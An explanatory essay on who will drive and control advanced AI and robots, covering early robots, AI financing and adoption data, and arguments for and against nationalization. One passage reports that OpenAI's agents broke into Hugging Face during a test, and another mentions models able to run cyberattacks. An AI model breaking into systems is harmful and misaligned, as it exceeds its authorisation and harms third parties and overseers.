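# Whether Companies or Governments Will Drive Advanced AI and Robots, and Who Would Control the Transition

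## What it means to drive the development of AI and robots

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that would otherwise take human thought, such as translating a letter, writing a program or planning a route. A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them physically under the control of a program. A humanoid robot has a roughly human shape, and its makers intend it for places built for people, with stairs, door handles and narrow aisles.

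Companies pay for most of the development of advanced AI and robots today. Governments are increasingly interested in it, and the customers include firms, armies, public offices and households. If the machines keep improving, they may eventually do most of the civilian and military work that people are now paid to do. The transition is the period in which they take over that work. People who expect a transition disagree about who will drive it and who will control it.

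Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, at least as well as they do. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any person or human organization in nearly every field. Neither term covers physical work. An AGI could draw up the plans for a house but would still need a bricklayer or a robot to build it, so the debate covers robots as well as software.

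A frontier developer is a company or public body that trains the most capable AI models of its time. Compute, the computing power needed to train and run AI models, comes from data centers full of specialized chips, which need a great deal of electricity. Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets, which for AI are mainly data centers, chips and power supply. Someone has to provide this money well before the data centers earn any of it back.

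### Four roles

Someone who claims that companies, or the Pentagon, are driving AI could mean any of four things.

In the simplest sense, driving the development of AI and robots means paying for the wages, machines and compute needed before there is anything to sell. The money may come from investors, the profits of an older business or a public research agency.

Choosing what to research is a different job. Funders have some say, but researchers usually know better what is feasible, and they often write the proposals that funders accept or reject.

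A customer can also drive development by being the first to buy at scale, which means ordering enough machines that the maker designs them around that kind of customer. Government purchasing is called procurement, and it includes the terms the government sets as a customer, such as security requirements or rules on who else may have the product.

Finally, an actor can drive development through the power to stop or redirect the work, even against the wishes of the people doing it. A funder can withhold the next payment, an owner can give orders, and a large customer can switch suppliers. A state has further powers, which vary considerably in strength. The Defense Production Act, a US law of 1950, lets the president give government orders priority and allocate materials for national defense. A company under such an order keeps its owners and its other business but must fill the government's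 order first. Nationalization goes much further, giving the state ownership or full control of a company or industry. In a centralized project, only one organization in a country or alliance may train the most capable models. This need not involve nationalization, because a government could in principle reserve that right for a single private company.

One organization can hold all four roles, as a state arsenal does when it designs, pays for and uses its own weapons. More often, several organizations share them. Two robots from the 1960s show how differently the roles can be divided.

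### Unimate, a private robot with a private customer

In 1954 the American inventor George Devol applied for a patent on "Programmed Article Transfer", an arm that would move objects by following stored instructions and that its user could reprogram for a different job. Devol was not sure how to pitch the idea to buyers, according to Smithsonian magazine's *How Robots Left the Lab and Started Helping Humans*. Two years later, at a party, he met Joseph Engelberger, who ran a company that made controls for heavy machinery. Engelberger later told the trade magazine Electronic Design that he soon talked his employer into licensing the patent. After changes at the company, he raised the money to buy its aerospace division along with the license, and he and Devol founded Unimation.

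The money was private. Weber (2016), researching early assembly robots for *Robot History Mystery*, found that Pullman, the railroad-car manufacturer, owned 51 percent of Unimation. The federal government's only visible role in these accounts was granting Devol his patent in June 1961.

Devol and Engelberger also chose what to work on, but with the customer in mind. Ready-made parts of the late 1950s were not good enough, so Unimation's engineers designed and machined practically every component themselves, according to History of Information's *George Devol Invents Unimate, the First Industrial Robot*. Engelberger expected manufacturers to resist, so he aimed the machine at tasks that harmed workers. According to Smithsonian magazine, this won over General Motors (GM). The arm weighed 4,000 pounds and cost $25,000. It moved red-hot metal castings into cooling liquid, a job that workers had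 done with tongs.

The Henry Ford's *Robot, First Unimate Robot Ever Installed on an Assembly Line, 1961* places the machine, now in the museum's collection, at GM's plant in Trenton, New Jersey, where it unloaded a die-casting press. An industry association dates the installation to 1959, but History of Information says Devol sold the first Unimate in 1960 and the robot went to GM in 1961, which fits the museum's record. The Unimate may not have been the first robot to work in a factory. Weber found a trade article from August 1961 describing a rival, the TransfeRobot, already at work in other factories, including a clock plant in Illinois where it oiled eight bearings in one second. This changes little about who drove the work, because the TransfeRobot came from a New York conglomerate and its users were also private manufacturers.

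GM was only testing robots when it had one arm in one plant, and it became a buyer at scale when it had 450 die-casting robots. Smithsonian magazine takes that figure from the industry association, which says the expansion happened "in short order". It probably took longer than that suggests, since Unimation spent years on market surveys and field tests before 1966.

Pullman, as majority owner of Unimation, could have stopped Unimate. GM, as a customer, could take its business elsewhere, and it later announced a partnership with Fanuc, a Japanese robot maker, according to the robotics site Robohub. Westinghouse bought Unimation for $107 million in 1982, and by 1988 the core team had left and the company had passed to Stäubli, a Swiss firm. Whether or not GM's decision led to these changes, Unimation had no way to prevent it.

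### Shakey, a public robot with no customer

Shakey came out of the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in Menlo Park, California. In November 1963 Charles Rosen, who led SRI's research on neural networks, wrote a memo proposing a mobile "automaton". Nilsson (2010), who worked on the project, describes a long search for a sponsor. The group made repeated trips to the Pentagon office of ARPA, the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (later DARPA), and sent the department a proposal in April 1964. That November Ivan Sutherland, then head of ARPA's computing office, issued a statement of the work the agency wanted. The resulting contract had a start date of March 17, 1966.

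The Defense Department was still funding robot research in 1972, when *Robot Research at Stanford Research Institute* (Raphael, 1972) acknowledged ARPA's support under a contract that an Army research office monitored.

It is harder to say who chose the research. The idea came from SRI, and *Shakey the Robot*, DARPA's own short account, also credits Rosen with the proposal. But SRI's wording shifted toward the sponsor's interests. In its April 1964 proposal, SRI promised machines for "tasks" then thought to require human intelligence. By December 1965, in the version reproduced in Cyberneticzoo's *1967*, SRI was promising machines for "reconnaissance missions" in an almost identical sentence.

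SRI built Shakey, a wheeled robot with a television camera, a range finder and bump detectors. It did no reconnaissance, and moved only among a few rooms with low walls and large painted boxes. A separate computer did the processing and sent commands by radio. Its planning program, STRIPS, stored what had to be true before each action Shakey could take, and what would become true or stop being true afterward. Given a goal, the program looked for an action that would help achieve it, then for actions that would make that one possible, and so on back to Shakey's current situation. A plan of about six steps took around two minutes. In one test, the researchers told Shakey in English to push a box off a platform. To do this, it had to plan to push a ramp up to the platform and roll up the ramp first. The Computer History Museum calls Shakey the first mobile robot to reason about its actions,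 and adds that it was "not a practical tool".

Nobody bought copies of Shakey, but the methods developed for it were used elsewhere. To get Shakey around obstacles, Nilsson and two colleagues devised a search procedure called A* (pronounced "A star"), which ranks each possible path by the distance already covered plus an estimate of the distance left. Nilsson quotes the technical head of a vehicle-navigation company, who wrote in 2002 that most of that industry used a variant of A*, and a computer-games consultant who ranked it above every other path-finding method in his field. The companies and households that eventually bought products using A* had no part in the Pentagon's decision to fund the work decades earlier.

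As the funder, DARPA had the power to stop SRI's work on the robot. SRI had large plans for more, but DARPA declined to fund them, and the project ended in 1972. Nilsson blames the agency's turn toward applied work in the early 1970s. His disappointment may have affected his view, though he also concedes that practical robots of this kind needed far more research and better computers. DARPA found it harder to redirect the researchers, who persuaded it to fund a new project with "obvious military relevance" that was, Nilsson writes, pretty much a continuation of the old one, except that a human carried out the computer's plans.

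Shakey's funding was typical of its field. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of government support for computing, traces the concept of AI to the private sector but finds that the field's growth depended largely on public money, with most federal funding coming from DARPA and other defense agencies. Most of the money behind today's frontier developers is private, but that alone does not determine who chooses the research, who will buy AI and robots in large quantities, or who could stop their development.

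### Four adoption routes

An adoption route is the kind of buyer through which a technology first spreads at scale. The four possible routes are firms, armies, civil governments and households. The first buyer could matter because the designs, prices and habits of control established in early sales tend to persist.

A firm buys a machine to do a job it already pays for, as GM did, so early products would suit particular workplaces, and managers and owners would control them. An army may accept a high price for something that works under attack, and may insist on secrecy and a say in who else gets it, which would put early control in a chain of command. A civil government buying for tax offices, hospitals or schools could require inspection and access in its contracts, but it would also gain the means to administer people's lives. Households need something cheap, safe and able to do many small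 chores, and millions of owners would then have control, unless the maker can still change or switch off the software remotely.

A technology can also move from one route to another. Engelberger started with robots for car factories, then founded a company to make robots that would carry meals and medicines through hospitals. He also hoped for household robots that would let more elderly people stay safely in their own homes, according to his obituary, the Association for Advancing Automation's *Joseph F. Engelberger, a Leader of the Robot Revolution, Dies at 90* (2015).

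### Five views and four questions

Opinion about the transition falls roughly into five camps.

- Companies will lead: private firms will pay for the work, decide its direction and sell the results, while governments regulate and buy.
- Governments will take over: as AI approaches AGI or superintelligence, states will decide that it matters too much for national security to stay in private hands.
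- Military demand will lead: armies will be the first to buy advanced AI and robots in large numbers, and civilian uses will follow from what they order.
- Household demand will lead: the home will be the market that decides which machines manufacturers build in quantity, above all in robotics.
- States will plan and companies will build: governments will set the goals and steer money and orders toward them, and firms will do the development and production.

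These views can be compatible because they do not all concern the same role. The military and household views are mainly about who the first large buyer will be. The takeover view is mainly about who can stop or redirect the work, so a person could hold it and still agree that companies will pay for everything until the takeover. In the planning view, the state decides much of the direction and firms do the building.

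The camps disagree on four questions. One is whether investors and company profits can keep covering the capital expenditure that frontier development requires. If they cannot, a state could end up paying for it without having planned to.

Another question is whether governments can direct companies they do not own. The companies have the engineers and the machines, but governments can use procurement, regulation and laws such as the Defense Production Act. Someone who thinks those tools are strong enough will see less need for nationalization.

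People also disagree about how each path would change who holds power. They worry about power concentration, in which a small group gains control over a state or economy without effective checks. That group could be company executives or government officials, and people who fear one may therefore prefer the other.

The remaining question is who receives the income. Most people of working age live on wages, and in a transition machines would do much of the work they are now paid to do. The income from that work would then go to whoever owns the machines, unless taxes or public ownership spread it more widely. For example, a sovereign wealth fund, which is a state-owned investment fund, could hold shares in AI companies without running them.

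## The view that companies will lead

People who expect companies to lead usually point first to revenue. A more capable model can attract more paying customers. The developer spends the income on compute and researchers to build a better model, which brings in more revenue. While this cycle continues, no legislature has to fund AI development. The Shakey robot project, by contrast, depended on public money and ended when DARPA declined to fund its next stage.

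### How the work could finance itself

Suppose a developer spends $1 billion training a model, which earns $1.5 billion after running costs before a rival makes it obsolete. The developer can then spend $1.5 billion training the next model without outside money. If the first model earns only $800 million, the developer needs outside money just to spend another $1 billion on training. Investors may provide it for years if they expect later models to earn more, so the work can stay private without paying for itself. But the work then depends on investors' expectations, and more money is at risk each time capital expenditure rises.

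The cycle, in which revenue from better models pays for the compute to improve them further, can break in several places. Customers may be content with last year's model, or a rival may sell an equally good one for less. Chips and electricity may run short, so that extra revenue buys little extra compute. More compute may also improve the models less than it used to.

Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software, can see what its business customers pay for AI. According to Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026), their AI spending rose 1.65 percent from September to October 2026. Developers usually charge by the token, a small piece of text, and spending on tokens grew 2.1 percent at OpenAI and 0.5 percent at Anthropic. Over a full year, those monthly rates would come to about 28 percent and 6 percent. One month is weak evidence, but this is slow growth for companies that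 hope to fund ever larger models. Usage grew much faster than spending because the average price of a million tokens fell 21 percent in a month. The lower price helps buyers but leaves developers with less revenue per token to fund their next models.

The revenue also comes from few customers. Ramp reports that 1 percent of businesses account for 80 percent of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue. The typical firm in that top group spends about $10,200 per employee per month on AI, while the median firm spends $16.32. Many of the big spenders are technology and finance companies that depend on venture capital. To that extent, the developers' revenue comes indirectly from investors, and the cycle finances itself less than it appears to.

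Other buyers may still appear. Engineering teams accounted for 72 percent of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department, but customer support's share rose from 0.8 percent in June to 13.3 percent in October. Ramp notes that support work may suit cheaper models, which would bring developers less money than programming does.

### Speed, pay and competition

Supporters of the company view also argue that companies would do the work better. A company with money and a site can start building a data center at once, whereas a government has to get a budget through a legislature and then run a procurement. The Washington Examiner's June 2026 opinion piece *The government has no business in AI* adds that later administrations could insist on union labor or American-made equipment, which would make a government data center more expensive and much slower to build. This is a reasonable guess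 about politics. Private data centers also face delays, since they too need permits and a connection to the grid.

Companies also have an advantage in pay. Few people know how to train a frontier model, and companies compete for them with high salaries and shares. Civil-service pay scales rarely allow such salaries, and a ministry has no shares to offer. A government can hire a contractor instead, as ARPA did with SRI, but a private organization still employs the researchers.

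Competition lets several firms try different approaches, so one firm's mistake does not delay the whole field. It also lets a newcomer win customers quickly. In October, 6.3 percent of businesses using Ramp paid Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, up 2.2 percentage points from a month earlier, compared with 44.8 percent for Anthropic and 40.6 percent for OpenAI. Customers face competitive pressure too, because a firm whose rivals automate may have to follow. The roboticist Hans Moravec imagined this process ending in companies with no human staff.

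But competition also lowers prices. Ramp expects a three-way race to put more pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic. The company view therefore depends on enough rivalry to keep developers moving and enough profit to pay for the next model, but more rivalry tends to mean less profit.

### The argument from electricity

Even if companies paid for everything, they could lose control of AI if governments decided it was too important to leave in private hands. Supporters of the company view respond that armies also depend on electricity, because the factories that make tanks and missiles run on it, and that steel, explosives and computing have been just as important. Yet no government set up a Manhattan Project, the secret wartime program that built the first atomic bombs, to control electricity. Private firms supplied much of it, and armed forces were customers, often not the largest.

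The US government can leave the early stages of B-2 bomber production open and guard only the last few, because that is where the secrets are. A rival state can obtain the electricity, steel and jet engines needed to make the plane, but it cannot build one without the blueprints and the engineers who understand them. Taking over the whole supply chain would cost the government a great deal and add very little protection.

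On this argument, a general AI model is like electricity. An army would combine the model with its own data, software and plans, and would keep those secret, as armies and intelligence agencies already know how to do. The developer could still sell the same model to banks and hospitals.

The precedents are more mixed than this suggests. The National Research Council found that public money paid for much of the early growth of AI research, so the US government was far more than a customer in computing. France nationalized most of its electricity industry in 1946, and Britain followed in 1948. Neither did so to protect a military secret, so these cases don't contradict the point about blueprints. But they show that governments can have other reasons for taking over a general technology, such as wanting to control prices or investment.

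Nuclear weapons are the obvious exception. A bomb has an immediate military use and no civilian buyers. The hardest part of making one is producing the nuclear material, which takes large plants that a state can find and guard. Training a frontier AI model is similar in that it takes huge numbers of specialized chips in one place, which gives governments a more convenient point of control than they had with electricity. The United States already restricts exports of the most advanced chips.

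How closely AI resembles the bomb depends on how much work it takes to adapt a general model for military use. If an army needs years of engineering to get anything useful out of the model, the comparison with electricity is a good one. If the model can plan and carry out a cyberattack on request, a government will want to guard the model itself. AI agents, which plan and carry out several steps on their own, have moved the technology toward the second case.

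Secrecy is also harder with AI than with power stations, because a thief can copy a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. The thief would still need chips to run the model but wouldn't have to pay to develop it. A government worried about this might impose strict security on a developer long before any army used its product. It could do so without owning the company, much as it does with private arms makers.

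The precedents also come mostly from peacetime. In early 1942 the US government stopped the production of civilian cars, and the car companies switched to making tanks, trucks and aircraft. The owners kept their factories, but the government decided what they made. The precedents are therefore decent evidence that military importance alone does not lead governments to take over an industry, but much weaker evidence of what governments would do if they came to see competition over AI as something close to war.

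### Thierer's case against government control

Whether governments should control AI is a separate question from whether they will. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026), Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, argues that they should not. Senator Bernie Sanders had recently proposed that the government own half of the large AI companies, and news outlets had reported that Trump administration officials were discussing shares or profit-sharing with developers. Thierer calls outright government ownership "hard" nationalization and arrangements such as equity stakes "soft" nationalization. He rejects both because he thinks they are based on the mistaken belief that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets.

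His main argument is that markets reveal which models, products and ways of doing business work, which nobody knows in advance. Firms try different ones, customers choose among them, and the failures lose money. A government that part-owned AI companies would have to decide which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop, so officials would be choosing in place of customers. They would also have a financial reason to protect the companies they had picked.

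Thierer also fears that a government model could threaten free speech. The Washington Examiner piece gives the example of deciding which sources a model should trust. If the government decided, the relative weight of the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* might depend on who was in power. Private developers face the same choice, but a user who dislikes the result can switch to a competitor. To address worries about safety or the distribution of wealth, Thierer prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

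The best reply is that discovery by trial and error works only when people can recover from the errors and the losses fall mainly on those who took the risk. A failed product costs its investors money, but a model that helped someone shut down a hospital's computers would hurt people who had never bought it. Competition also gives each developer a reason to release its model before a rival does. Thierer traces the latest calls for nationalization to Anthropic's warning that its Claude Mythos model was too powerful for immediate public release. Anthropic held the model back without government ownership, which helps his case, but nothing in the market required it to, and a less cautious competitor might have released the model.

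His "soft" category also covers very different arrangements. A public fund with non-voting shares would collect dividends without choosing any technology, so the objection that officials would be picking winners applies much less to it. The government might still be tempted to write rules that favored its own holdings.

Thierer can reply that regulation would deal with dangerous models and that ownership would add nothing. That may well be right, but it depends on regulators being able to tell which models are dangerous and make the companies obey, and many supporters of stronger control doubt that regulators can do this.

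### What firms are buying

The evidence that firms will be the main buyers of robots is strong. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, counts the industrial robots, mostly programmable arms, that factories install each year. Its *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025) reports 542,000 installations in 2024. Its *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, published in September 2026, reports more than 600,000 in 2025, up 11 percent. The federation expects 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029.

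American firms installed almost 38,500 robots in 2025. The International Federation of Robotics' *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026) gave a preliminary count of 38,000, including 13,500 in the car industry. Carmakers are still the largest American customers, more than sixty years after General Motors tried out its first Unimate. Total installations grew after two years of decline. Carmakers' purchases fell by 1 percent, however, and the growth came from food producers and from non-manufacturing areas such as warehousing and logistics (Manufacturing Dive, 2026).

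These figures are weaker evidence about advanced AI than about robots, because many industrial robots repeat a fixed program and need little or no AI. Governments may also influence firms' purchases, since 59 percent of the 2025 installations were in China, which has a national robotics strategy.

The main official source on businesses' use of AI in the United States is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The software developer Simon Willison traced its methods and wording in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026). Every two weeks the bureau sends the survey to 200,000 businesses from a panel of 1.2 million, so each business answers once every twelve weeks. Until November 2025 the bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". It now asks about use "in any of its business functions".

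Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* criticized the bureau's old survey question for leaving out internal work such as finance, and for confusing software companies, which do not make goods in the ordinary sense. With the new question, the measured share of businesses using AI doubled to about 20 percent in early 2026, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* (2026). Most of the jump between the two series comes from the change in wording, but the share also grew under each question. Under the old one, it rose by 68 percent in a year, or 3.9 percentage points, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). Under the new one, it rose from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, in the series that a consultancy compiled for Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

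The bureau changed the survey's wording again after an executive order of September 2026 told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". From October 19 the survey used that name, with a note giving the old one. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reported that in the next results the share of firms answering yes fell to 24.2 percent, while the share answering "do not know" rose from 9.6 to 13.9 percent. Nobody has shown that the new name caused this rise, but the change is a reason to treat the latest figures with some caution.

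Other sources give much higher numbers. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveys executives in four countries. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports the annual survey by the consulting firm McKinsey. Ramp uses payment data instead of a survey.

| Source | Who is covered | What counts as use | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kent Applied, from Census data | US businesses, September–October 2026 | Use in any business function in the last two weeks | 24.6% |
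| Ramp | Ramp's business customers, October 2026 | Paying for AI | 56.8% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Nearly 6,000 senior executives at US, UK, German and Australian firms | The firm actively uses AI | 69% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | 1,719 employees and managers in 97 nations, May–June 2026 | Regular use in at least one business function | Nearly 90% |

Much of the gap comes from company size. In the Census data, about 41 percent of firms with 250 or more employees used AI by early October, against 23 percent of those with one to four, by Willison's averages. Most firms are tiny, so they dominate any count that weights every firm equally. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), which used the same Census survey, found that 18 percent of firms used AI last winter, but 32 percent did when larger employers were given more weight. More than a third of McKinsey's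 respondents work for organizations with over $1 billion in annual revenue. The Census figure is therefore the better guide to the ordinary American firm, while the McKinsey survey is more useful for large companies.

McKinsey also asked how far organizations were using AI agents in each business function. It defined agents as systems, built on general-purpose models, that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow by themselves. Among respondents from organizations with revenue above $1 billion, 40 percent said their organization was "scaling" agents in at least one function, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share stayed at 22 percent among respondents from smaller organizations. Large companies are therefore the first to adopt agents, which may be the form in which AI takes over whole jobs.

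### Why use can spread before profits

So far, most companies have not reported higher profits from AI. In the McKinsey survey, 80 percent of respondents said AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37 percent said it had added anything to their organization's earnings before interest and taxes, about the same as a year earlier. Yotzov and colleagues found that nine in ten executives saw no effect from AI on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years.

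One reason is that much of the use is light. The executives in that study used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and a business that tried AI once in two weeks would count as a user in the Census survey.

Saving time also doesn't always save money. An accountant who finishes a report in one hour instead of three still draws the same salary. Her firm gains only if she spends the other two hours on something valuable or if it can manage with fewer accountants. Such cuts are still uncommon. Bonney and colleagues found that 66 percent of the firms that used AI used it to help with tasks, while only 2 percent reported employment reductions.

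Larger gains may require a firm to reorganize its work, which is slow. Many early factory owners replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts. Electricity brought larger gains once each machine had its own motor and the owners could rearrange the factory floor. The McKinsey results fit this pattern. Tinkoff and colleagues compared the other respondents with the 6 percent who credited AI with at least 5 percent of earnings and described its value as significant. Nearly three-quarters of that 6 percent said their organizations had fundamentally redesigned workflows, against a quarter of the rest. But this group had only 92 people, who were judging their own employers, and successful companies may find it easier to reorganize.

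Companies have to pay for AI right away, and one respondent in five said that operating costs had limited their organization's use of it. Even firms that do save money may not keep the savings. If every insurer can process claims more cheaply, competition will push premiums down, and the benefit will go to policyholders.

None of this refutes the self-financing argument, because developers need their customers to keep paying, and customers may be willing to wait for benefits. Sixty percent of McKinsey's respondents expected their organizations to spend more on AI over the next year. The executives in the four-country study predicted that AI would raise productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4 percent over the next three years.

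A US Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper, described by TechInformed (2026), compared firms' expectations about AI with what happened later. Firms have become good at predicting whether they will use AI. In late 2025, just over 20 percent expected to be using it within six months, and just over 21 percent were. But the reasons early adopters gave for using it did not consistently match later results in their industries. If the expected gains fail to appear, the many firms that now spend a few dollars per employee will have little reason to spend more, and developers will still depend on a small group of heavy users and on their investors.

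## The view that governments will take over

The best-known prediction that the US government would take control of AI development comes from *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He wrote that he would almost never support heavy government involvement in an industry, and that working at an AI company had persuaded him to make an exception. But his main claim was that the government would take over by about 2027 or 2028, whether or not people wanted it to.

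### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner expects AI to become powerful enough to decide military conflicts, while private companies remain unable to stop foreign spies from stealing it. He predicts that officials will realize this, probably after a frightening demonstration of what AI can do, and that the leading developers will then merge into a state-led project. He puts "voluntarily" in quotation marks when describing the merger, presumably because he expects the companies to have little choice.

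The government would not have to own the companies. Boeing and Lockheed Martin are private, but the Defense Department is a major customer, and they need the US government's approval to sell weapons abroad. Aschenbrenner imagined a similar arrangement, a joint venture between cloud companies, AI developers and the government. Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and electricity, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Once the danger had passed, the companies could return to civilian products, much as Boeing went from building bombers to the 707 airliner.

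### Does AI decide who wins?

Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to make the entire US arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s. A superintelligence might break into any computer system or direct swarms of drones that could destroy a country's nuclear weapons before that country could use them. A lead of a few months might then be enough to win.

This view depends on AI improving very quickly. Kannegieter's *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024) objected that Aschenbrenner's case for AGI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. But Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026) found that, by May 2026, most of Aschenbrenner's forecasts about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on course. For example, he expected AI to go from scoring 60 percent on a test of graduate-level science questions to mastering it within one or two generations of models. By May 2026,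 the best model scored 94.3 percent.

The military evidence is more limited. The Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* reports that the first models able to carry out advanced cyberattacks appeared in 2026. In December the National Security Agency urged "immediate" upgrades to encryption standards after disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, although the White House said the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. These events show that AI matters a great deal for national security, but not that it determines who wins. That claim depends on superintelligence, which nobody has built yet.

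### Can companies keep out spies?

Aschenbrenner thought no private company could protect its models' weights if China made stealing them a top priority. The intelligence agencies would have to vet and monitor researchers, make them work in secure rooms and guard the data centers. He thought this was reason enough for a government project, and that the discovery of Chinese spies inside an AI company might well trigger one.

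Events have not yet settled the matter. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, called it "entirely possible" that China is stealing model weights from American companies. If so, he said, China may have fuller access to the best models than the US government has. He did not identify a theft. The China scandal that occupied Congress in early December was about hardware. Lawmakers questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed, and he said he had not known.

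Even if theft is as easy as Aschenbrenner feared, governments could address it without a merger. Wiblin suggests a law that would make companies fix their security before they train more powerful models. Guarding the weights also protects only part of a country's lead. Dubach points out that ideas spread through published papers and reverse engineering, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025 on a fraction of the budget of the leading American developers.

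### Have officials noticed?

Aschenbrenner expected the government to be slow and then act suddenly, as it had with the atomic bomb and Covid-19. Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about the bomb in 1939, but Enrico Fermi, whose experiments were essential to the project, received only $6,000 after months of waiting, and the full-scale effort didn't begin until December 1941. In early 2020 many officials dismissed Covid-19, but within weeks Congress was spending more than a tenth of the country's annual output.

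Events support this part of the argument most clearly. One of the frightening demonstrations Aschenbrenner had in mind was an AI system hacking critical systems by itself. In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face is not a critical system like a power grid, but the incident alarmed Congress.

The executive branch had already begun to act. In June President Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release. ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cites a July CNBC report that the administration was deciding which companies could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the administration approved releases. By October Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) was calling the arrangement a de facto licensing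 system, although the administration had not published rules for it. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that Trump chose Clayton that month to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".

Most of this assumes that private companies will keep building the models. In September six of them signed a one-page accord with the White House, which Trump described as "self-policing" (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). At a meeting in December they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). Members of Congress want stronger rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would let the government block dangerous models. None of the main provisions it describes would merge the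 companies.

### The merger that has not happened

Dubach found no merger, no trillions from Congress and no coalition of democracies building AI together. The government had not used the Defense Production Act to create a national project. It had loosened its controls on chip exports, and in December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell more advanced chips to China in return for 25 percent of the revenue. Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed, so he could still be right, but a government preparing for a desperate race with China would probably not allow those sales.

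Defense contracting has grown, though it is still far from the Boeing model. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. That is very little compared with a submarine contract, as Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy* pointed out, or with what these companies spend. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim et al., 2026). A listed company can still work mainly for the military, as Lockheed Martin does, but merging several listed companies would require agreement from many more owners.

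The weakest step in the argument is the claim that official alarm will lead to a merger. The Covid example shows that Congress can spend huge sums quickly, but not that the government will take over an industry. During the pandemic, the government bought vaccines from competing drug companies and left the companies separate. Officials who fear AI can also license it, restrict who may use it or order better security.

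A merger would still offer a government speed, which those measures don't. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimated that putting the country's computing resources under one organization would allow larger training runs about a year sooner. By the end of 2027, a national project with more money could reach a scale that the researchers had otherwise considered possible by 2030. The cost would not rule out such a project, since it would take a smaller share of the economy each year than the Apollo moon program did. But none had begun by December 2026, so the 2027 date now looks too early.

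It is less clear that Washington wants AI to advance faster. Wiblin cites polling in which 67 percent of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent said too slowly. The SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest of the three bills, would let a federal agency limit how fast a developer's models improve. Concern about AI could therefore lead to much tighter government control without the race that Aschenbrenner expected. A sudden Chinese lead, or proof that China had stolen an American model, might change that.

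### What Altman and Karp said

In March 2026, while the Pentagon was in a dispute with Anthropic over the use of its models, two technology executives talked about nationalization. Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, which sells software to the armed forces, told an industry summit that if Silicon Valley both took away white-collar jobs and refused to help the military, the government would nationalize its technology. "It might be better if building AGI were a government project," said Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. But he added that this did not seem very likely on the current path, and that a close partnership between governments and AI companies was important.

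Karp has since become more definite. In June he said he had been warning other executives for six months, and he predicted full nationalization within two years, according to The Next Web's *Palantir's Karp says Sanders will regret only asking for 50%* (2026). He knows the Pentagon well, so his prediction deserves some weight. But he had a reason to exaggerate, since he was trying to persuade other companies to cooperate with the military, which is Palantir's business. People close to the administration disagreed about where it was heading. David Sacks, Trump's former chief AI adviser, opposed even partial government ownership that month, as Ma (2026) reported in *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*.

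### Should the public control AI?

Some people want a government takeover, and most of their reasons do not depend on Aschenbrenner's timetable. One is that AI is too dangerous for any company to control. Aschenbrenner compares private control of superintelligence to letting Elon Musk command the nuclear arsenal. Democracies put elected governments in charge of their armed forces, and generals are supposed to refuse illegal orders. AI companies' safeguards are much newer. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman, but about 700 employees threatened to leave and he was back within five days.

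That episode is good evidence that one company's board could not control its chief executive, but weaker evidence for a sudden merger under the state. Aschenbrenner calls his argument Burkean, after Edmund Burke, the 18th-century thinker who valued long-lasting institutions. As Dubach notes, Burke also distrusted rapid change, and might have preferred stronger company governance and several competing developers.

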